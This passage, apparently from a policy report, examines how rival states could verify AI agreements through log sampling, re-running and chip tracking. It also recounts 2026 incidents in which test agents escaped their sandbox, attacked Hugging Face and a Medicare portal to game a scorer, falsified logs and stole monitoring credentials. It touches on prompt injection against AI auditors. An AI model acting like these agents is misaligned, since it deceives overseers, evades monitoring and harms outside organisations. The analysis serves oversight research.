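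Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a voluntary exchange, though, access is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, because a government that hesitates to send its rival a monthly count of scans is unlikely to let that rival install monitoring equipment in its data centre.

### Three thousand checks

The clusters cannot re-run everything, because that would take about as much computing as the original work. They can check a random sample instead. If a share *f* of the records is false and the inspecting state checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

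*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.*

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 0.999. The probability that all 3,000 sampled records are sound is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, so the inspecting state has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is almost the same whether the host keeps a million records or a billion. The last column below applies the formula to much rarer cheating than Cankaya's table covers.

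| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.001% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating but can easily miss a few forbidden acts. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs that answer about 17 billion requests a day. If roughly 11,000 checks a day find no violations, the inspecting state can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly 5 million requests a day.

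Ten scans of a rival's networks might matter more than 5 million forbidden requests to a chatbot. If the flaw-finding system produced a million records in a month and ten of them recorded such scans, 3,000 random checks would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300,000 checks.

The inspecting state can improve its odds by choosing some records deliberately. It could use the index to request every record that the host has labelled as an instruction to the scanner, then sample the rest to test whether the host labelled them honestly. It could also use its own evidence. For example, if equipment on its network logged a probe at 14:02, it could challenge every hash that arrived around that minute.

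The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only half of the false records examined, the probability of finding at least one in 3,000 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

### What the odds mean for a cheat

A covert adversary has a reason not to cheat if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. At a detection probability of 95 per cent, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the expected gain. At 3 per cent, it has to be about 34 times as large. Even the lower probability can still deter cheating, because the risk accumulates over repeated audits. A state that made ten forbidden scans every month would face a 30 per cent chance of detection over a year of monthly audits.

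Old records add to a cheating host's risk of being caught. The host has committed itself to the records and must keep them, so the inspecting state can recheck them years later with better software. A host that cheats therefore has to evade software that does not exist yet. However, a government can build a replica of the monitoring system, practise attacks on it in private, and use only one that has worked reliably. It might then rate its chances of escaping detection much higher than the inspecting state would.

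### When the second run gives a different answer

An honest host can fail the re-run because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits, but a single reply involves billions of additions. The order of these additions can depend on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference in the results can change which word the model produces, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

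Cankaya's remedy is for the host to record everything that affects the rounding:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the numerical format the host used
- how the host divided the model among its chips
- the versions of the software
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. The host must also avoid operations whose order depends on which part of a chip finishes first. If the model generates words partly at random, the host must record the random numbers too. The auditing computers can then imitate the original order of the additions, even on different chips.

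Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. He describes the software as a proof of concept, not optimised for speed. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that emulating an AI chip can cost about 10,000 times as much as using one. Imitating only the arithmetic may be much cheaper, but the states would need to know the cost before deciding how many records to check.

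The states could use existing statistical tests to accept replies that match approximately. That would be easier, but any permitted variation gives the host some freedom to hide messages in the replies.

### Error or cheating

Cankaya treats three kinds of audit failure differently. If the host cannot produce a record, or the record does not match its hash, the host has failed outright. If the second run produces a different reply, the host may have given false technical details or disguised the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters' results differ, no answer leaves the room and an investigation begins.

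Even an outright failure could have an innocent cause, such as a broken disk, and the more records are checked, the more likely such a fault is to turn up. If each of an honest host's records has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the host will fail at least one of 3,000 checks about 26 per cent of the time.

A failed check is easier to investigate than a strange power reading, because the states can repeat it using the stored record. If the auditing equipment was at fault, the mismatch should disappear on another machine. If the host's chip made an error during the original computation, the mismatch will remain, just as it would if the host had cheated. The states could then examine neighbouring records, because a disguised job is likely to leave a cluster of failures, while random errors should be rare and scattered.

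Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The inspecting state could first ask for clarification, then conduct a focused investigation or more intrusive checks of a narrow area, and only then demand a temporary halt to some computers or impose partial penalties. In a voluntary exchange, only the milder responses would be available, and the host could refuse even those. The states should at least agree on the expected rate of honest failures before the first audit, because afterwards each side will have a reason to argue for a different number.

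### A true record of a disguised scan

A successful re-run shows that a particular model gave a particular reply to a particular request, but not what happened to the reply after it left the servers. For example, the model may have written "scan HOME-17", and a small program outside the monitored boundary may have replaced HOME-17 with the address of a foreign network. The taps would have recorded the traffic correctly and the re-run would match, so inspectors would wrongly conclude that the system had scanned its owner's network.

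The states could extend the taps to the machines that carry out the scans, but the rival's equipment would then have to process more ordinary government traffic. The inspecting state's own network logs may be a better check, because the host cannot rewrite them.

Cankaya would let AI models read the records inside the sealed room to check compliance with rules that require judgement. He cites an experimental protocol in which the AI auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can leak.

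Such auditors would make mistakes, as the AI judges in the governments' joint tests did. The host could also cause mistakes by planting instructions in a record for the auditor to approve it. Cankaya lists resistance to this trick, called prompt injection, as an unsolved problem. He argues that the auditor need not be perfect as long as it detects enough violations and raises few false alarms. That is reasonable when a cheat has to break the rules thousands of times, but less so when a cheat needs only a few scans.

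### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues split verification into four tasks. The inspecting state has to check that the host did its declared work as described, that this work obeyed the rules, that the host did no undeclared work in known data centres, and that it has no unknown data centres. A host that wants to cheat would sensibly exploit whichever task the inspecting state performs worst, so strong evidence on three tasks does not make up for weak evidence on the fourth.

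The RAND paper identifies six largely independent layers of evidence, three technical and three based on people.

| Layer | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work each chip did | A rival may not trust the chip's makers, and flaws in the hardware are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Traffic to compare with the declared work | The most thorough taps require redesigned hardware next to the chips |
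| Analog sensors | Power and other readings that show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from employees | A state may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can rarely check it |

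Cankaya's design belongs mainly to the second layer. It avoids the redesigned hardware by tapping only the links that carry requests and replies into and out of a group of servers. Baker and colleagues think taps that far from the chips may work better as a supplement to re-running than as a guarantee on their own, and Cankaya combines taps with re-running.

The layers can also protect each other. To defeat the taps, a government might need engineers to alter the equipment, guards to ignore the tampering and managers to keep a false index. Each of them could become a whistleblower or an intelligence source. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model, for example, named 287 contributors. To stop a government from silencing its staff, Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, limited to agreed questions so that the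 employees do not reveal other secrets.

People are a weaker safeguard against a small military project. A flaw-finding system might need only a few carefully selected operators, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the layers based on people would be robust for uses that small. They also expect AI to reduce how many engineers a project needs.

### The data centre without a tap

The inspecting state cannot use a log to detect a data centre that adds no records to it. Raising the number of checks from 3,000 to 3 million would not help, because the formula applies only to records that exist.

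Evidence about such a site has to come from elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a government can use without the suspect's permission, and a way to evade each.

| Method | What might give the site away | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
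| Energy monitoring | Unexplained use of electricity | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | Unusual imports of AI chips | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors or local residents | Keep the organisation small and secret |

A state would have to defeat several of these methods at once to hide a large site. Tracking the chips may be more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (by Scher and Thiergart) recommends this over relying on finding secret buildings, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites. The supply chain for advanced chips is also easier to monitor because it is narrow.

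Baker and colleagues describe how an inspecting state could check the locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. By the same sampling formula, if a state had registered 4 million chips and moved 4,000 of them (0.1 per cent) to a secret site, 3,000 random checks would very probably find at least one missing chip. But the register has to be complete, and it would not include chips that a state bought before the agreement, smuggled in or made without declaring them.

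Even a good register would cover only large projects. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could exempt users of small quantities. A few servers in a ministry's basement might be enough to run one copy of the flaw-finding system.

### Years of research, or inspectors now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. But the agreements it rates as verifiable today are those in which states share or pool something, such as chips or knowledge of AI risks. It rates rules on what data centres compute as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and rules on AI weapons as verifiable only to a limited extent even then.

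One of Harack and colleagues' two main approaches resembles Cankaya's, since it uses network hardware to commit the host to its traffic. But they would examine the data in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. This would concentrate the security effort in one place, but encrypted secrets would have to leave the host's building. They also advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. To follow this advice, a government that has already put its flaw-finding system inside an intelligence agency would have to move the system.

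They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody has built or stress-tested many of these technologies. They want pilot projects first, then attacks by the world's best security teams, and mass production only after that. This caution is justified for rival states, because their confidence in a device depends on how long skilled attackers have tried and failed to defeat it.

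*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the great majority of its methods need years of research, and calls the trusted computers needed for re-running work "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid that requirement by using three separately trusted clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify* argues that verification could start sooner, because physical access can often take the place of missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

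Inspectors could also check a physical limit on how much data a group of chips can exchange with the outside, which would not require seeing the host's code. The paper gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of requests and replies, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model across many sites.

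These measures could support a declaration about the number of chips or the absence of large training runs, but they would not show which networks a system had scanned. They also depend on strong political will, and a state that sends voluntary reports may regard admitting foreign inspectors as a much larger concession than sharing a log.

### What engineers have built

Several parts of the design are already in commercial use for other purposes. Cankaya says that the German stock-exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, time-stamp and store trading traffic. Around 100 American communications companies use probes that copy traffic for lawful interception. These examples show that taps can work at scale, but their owners do not have to convince a hostile government that the equipment works as claimed.

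Other parts exist only as research prototypes. A team at Rice University programmed a network switch to remove hidden messages from passing traffic at high speed. The treaty version would need to do this with fixed circuits, which nobody has made. Another group built a small device that releases a processor's output only after checking the computation. Its design is 3,543 lines of code, short enough for engineers to try to prove mathematically that it works correctly.

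A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the sealed room. The host would prove that the declared model had produced a given reply, without any rival device handling the readable data. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). At that speed, 3,000 checks would occupy 28 GPUs for a day. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long per proof. Current methods usually reveal the model's architecture, and they do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of an AI chip.

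The pilot closest to an exchange between institutions used the first of the RAND layers. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets several parties combine secret data in an agreed program and see only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used it in this pilot with the American AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They ran safety tests on AI while keeping the sensitive material confidential.

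The pilot is encouraging for the host, because a government tested a company's AI without open access to the company's secrets. But the two parties were not adversaries. A British institute and an American company may both be willing to rely on an American chip, while China would have little reason to trust the same chip to protect its secrets from the United States. Baker and colleagues also expect that attackers could break current versions of confidential computing, and report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions and related security features in 2024 alone.

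## What agent logs showed in the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and at a British government institute targeted outside organisations without being told to. Investigators then had to work out from logs what the agents had done and why. This was easier than it would be between rival states, because the operators had not ordered the actions and mostly helped to explain them, but one intrusion still went unnoticed for almost two months.

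### Two logs of one attack

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way to get it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which staff analysed with AI in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran a model with public weights on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Similar safeguards might block a state from using commercial models to analyse a log from a rival's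 flaw-finding system.

The log recorded the attacker's actions but did not identify the attacker. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model powered it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's servers prompted an internal investigation.

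On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

The attribution thus came from comparing records that two organisations had made separately, much as a state could compare a rival's missile-test tape with the signals it had intercepted itself. But the comparison happened only because OpenAI searched its files and called Hugging Face, whereas a hostile operator would have kept quiet. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.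 For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public evidence could not have ruled out a Chinese origin.

### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on its premises between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list two main sources:

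- 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised on an internal server, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

The records showed that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had used the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The reviewers could identify the agent that started the board, the agents that assigned work, and the day on which most of the others turned to Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. Power readings from the same chips would have shown only that the chips were running inference.

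The logs also helped explain how the trouble began. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

Nobody could read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The reviewers delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The reviewing agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to plant malicious code without making clear that the act was malicious.

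The assistants also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The reviewers saw no specific case of lying but could not rule it out. Two states sharing logs would at least want to avoid having a model judge its own. More time would also have helped, since METR acknowledged, according to The Decoder, that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

### Checking for missing entries

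The reviewers tested the completeness of their records in a way that states could copy. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had small gaps and some ended early, so they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

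The sample came from the board, so it did not include files that some agents exchanged through outside services. The reviewers think these exchanges were a small share of the communication.

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the reviewers already had. A rival state that received the first batch would have had no right to a second under a voluntary exchange.

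OpenAI also set the dates the review covered and agreed the questions. The review therefore left out the agents' use of improvised message boards in May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the reviewers say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Approximate times were enough to reconstruct the attack, but a state trying to match a single probe with an entry in a rival's log would need exact ones.

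### Disagreement about the motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seemed to be a less important goal. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks.

Evidence from the victim, Hugging Face, fits both accounts. The company, quoted by Schneier, found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

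The disagreement is small, because on either account the agents were trying to cheat on a test. But it arose even though both sets of investigators had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and neither had a reason to see the other as an enemy. If a rival state's agents had entered a government network, officials would have to judge from less evidence whether the agents were exploring it, stealing from it or preparing to damage it.

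### Records within the agents' reach

The agents also falsified some of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI confirms that agents tried to tamper with their logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the transcripts that the reviewers received. Neither report settles this, and the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. The reviewers also say they might have missed skilful tampering, but they would then have expected to find some attempts that were better than the crude tests and short of a perfect forgery.

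According to the reviewers, the agents whose reasoning they examined were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. This would do little to reassure another state, which would still receive a false entry.

In the earlier cases, the inspecting state mainly had to worry that the host would forge the evidence. With AI agents, even an honest host can unknowingly pass on a false log. If the agent altered an entry before the host's software signed it, the signature will not reveal the change.

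Hashing log entries early would make later changes detectable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of each message to an outside party as it arrived, the reviewers could have checked whether any messages had been deleted or edited.

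On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had stolen access to a store of 956 passwords and keys, including credentials for the tool's own sensors. The records should therefore come from equipment that the agents cannot reach, and a separate company account or password is not enough protection.

The network taps in Cankaya's design would be safer, but if an agent sent a false message, they would record it as sent. The inspecting state would therefore still want a record from the system on which the agent acted, such as Hugging Face's log in July.

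### How far to trust logged reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. The reviewers relied heavily on this text for their conclusions about the agents' motives. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and many recognised, before joining the attack on Hugging Face, that it was outside their task.

The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The reviewers are not sure why the agents assumed this, but they suggest that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training models on their chains of thought may have left the agents unconcerned about who reads their reasoning.

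If that is the reason, the frankness might not last in an exchange between states. A host that knew its rival would read the reasoning could train its model to write something reassuring. An honest host might get the same result by accident if penalising alarming phrases taught the model to leave them out. A model could also act on considerations it never writes down.

Logged reasoning is therefore better evidence of bad intentions than of good ones. If the flaw-finding system's log contains a plan to enter a foreign network, the other state should take it seriously. But that state learns rather little from a log that contains only talk of repairs, and should then give more weight to actions it can check against its own records.

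OpenAI now relies on reasoning for its own monitoring. It says its current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, so catching a new incident early would be stronger evidence.

The reasoning is also among the things developers least want to publish. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim excerpts in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property.

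### Logs that nobody was reading

| Incident in 2026 | When the agents acted | When the operator found out | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An alarm about later activity on OpenAI's own servers |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | A search of old logs |
| UK government tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alarm about outgoing network traffic |

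OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and discovered the improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on. At least some of the necessary information had been recorded in time, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what it meant.

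The Australian case took far longer. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from government documents. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency in charge, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

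OpenAI sent the notice to an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after it was sent. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

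Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face had noticed its intruder and kept a log, but the Australian government depended entirely on the operator to search its own records and disclose the breach.

Reviewing agent logs is expensive. In the autumn, OpenAI was using around 7,000 GPUs and spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. A state that keeps complete logs may therefore be unable to say what is in them, and its rival might reasonably find that hard to believe.

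The fastest response came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

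The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, the institute's general network monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. No system was monitoring the agents' work for such behaviour in real time. Staff later used the transcripts to look for other cases, combining automated scans with expert reading.

Even with the transcripts, the institute could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort, so the institute does not treat them as separate incidents. Another government might have reported the same events as one incident or as ten, so two states that exchange monthly counts would first have to agree on what counts as one incident.

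An operator that reports its own agents' misconduct may not be believed either. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that, after the British disclosure, some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts to show off the developers' powerful new tools. A rival government could read such a report as a boast or a veiled threat.

A notification deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within a day of discovery, Australia would have learned of the breach roughly four weeks earlier. The breach would still have gone unreported for up to 55 days, because an operator cannot report a breach it has not yet found in its own logs.

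## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach had been slow to reach the right officials even in Australia, a US ally.

### Two announcements in September

Official talks on AI were already on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold them (South China Morning Post, 2026). The United States proposed a system of incident notices on 20 September, when Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan quotes Bessent as saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers is very important.

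President Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both items the next day but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements together, and their wording is otherwise almost identical.

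The White House maintained that the two sides had agreed on the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The difference in wording hardly matters while both names cover the same systems. But an incident notice has to specify the kind of system involved, so the two governments will need some shared definitions.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The plan also gives the recipient no way to verify a notice. Trump did not sound eager to supply much evidence either. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters after the summit, "I'm not looking to open it up," because he believed the United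 States was at least a year ahead.

### A speech and an unwritten understanding

Bessent described the plan further on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). In the passages quoted by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

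Advice on testing could make both countries' models safer, but it is not telemetry, because it contains no record of what a system did in use. Bessent told reporters on 20 September that the dialogue had been established, but *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported him as saying in November that the two countries were still establishing it.

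Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included this.

In 2024, the White House had published a narrower US–China agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but it has no agreed wording to which either government can hold the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the principle but told VOA that there were still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

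Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that "communication between our teams should also keep pace", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. As of December 2026, there is no public record that the AI dialogue held its November session, or that the governments have settled on triggers, contacts or a data format for the channel, though they may have done some of this in private.

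### What would count as an incident

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

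The choice of threshold would have mattered in the incidents of 2026. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, but Chan's might not have, because the agent broke into a statistics portal. Given how many organisations OpenAI had to inform, a low threshold could produce a stream of mostly minor notices. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused for a year, and nobody would know whether it worked.

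*Before the first AI crisis*, an essay by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. That favours a low threshold for sending messages, at least between technical staff, while serious cases could go to more senior officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

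Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Like other alerts, the channel would work better for accidents, because an attacker could falsely claim that an agent had escaped. The government that receives the message may not know which kind of incident has happened.

A government also can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably some technical staff dedicated to the work. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a key missing element.

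### How much trust the channel needs

At a Brookings event in October, Chan proposed a way to start without settling the definitions. Under "selective sharing", each side would offer limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, before negotiating detailed requirements. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also hoped for technical exchanges, for example on testing models that behave differently when they detect a test.

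James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, partly because the data needed for such negotiations do not exist. The lack of data is a good reason to keep treaty language out of the first talks, but also a reason to exchange some data, since otherwise the shortage will continue.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes cooperation is complicated by China being close enough to the United States in AI to think it can catch up. He still sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, as does Lonergan, who notes that both governments want AI's military advantages and fear its risks. A 2021 Chinese position paper, for example, warned of "strategic miscalculation" and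 escalation.

Chinese scholars have been somewhat more hopeful. A centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" after the May summit. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the proposed channel "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. He wants designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures to help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

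Sun is probably right about short factual notices, but sharing full logs would require much more trust. If McGuire is right, exchanging logs is well beyond what either government would accept now.

Existing channels between China and the United States have also tended to fail when most needed. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two countries have held military talks on safety at sea since 1998, but these stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

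### The warning centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once planned a more ambitious channel for missile warnings. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off northern Norway that resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

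Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warning data about missile launches. In June 2000, Clinton and President Putin signed a memorandum to create a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side. When either country's satellites or radars detected a launch, its officers would report the time, the general class of missile, the launch area, the direction and the expected impact. If one country's equipment showed an attack that the other's had not detected, the officers could investigate together before anyone retaliated.

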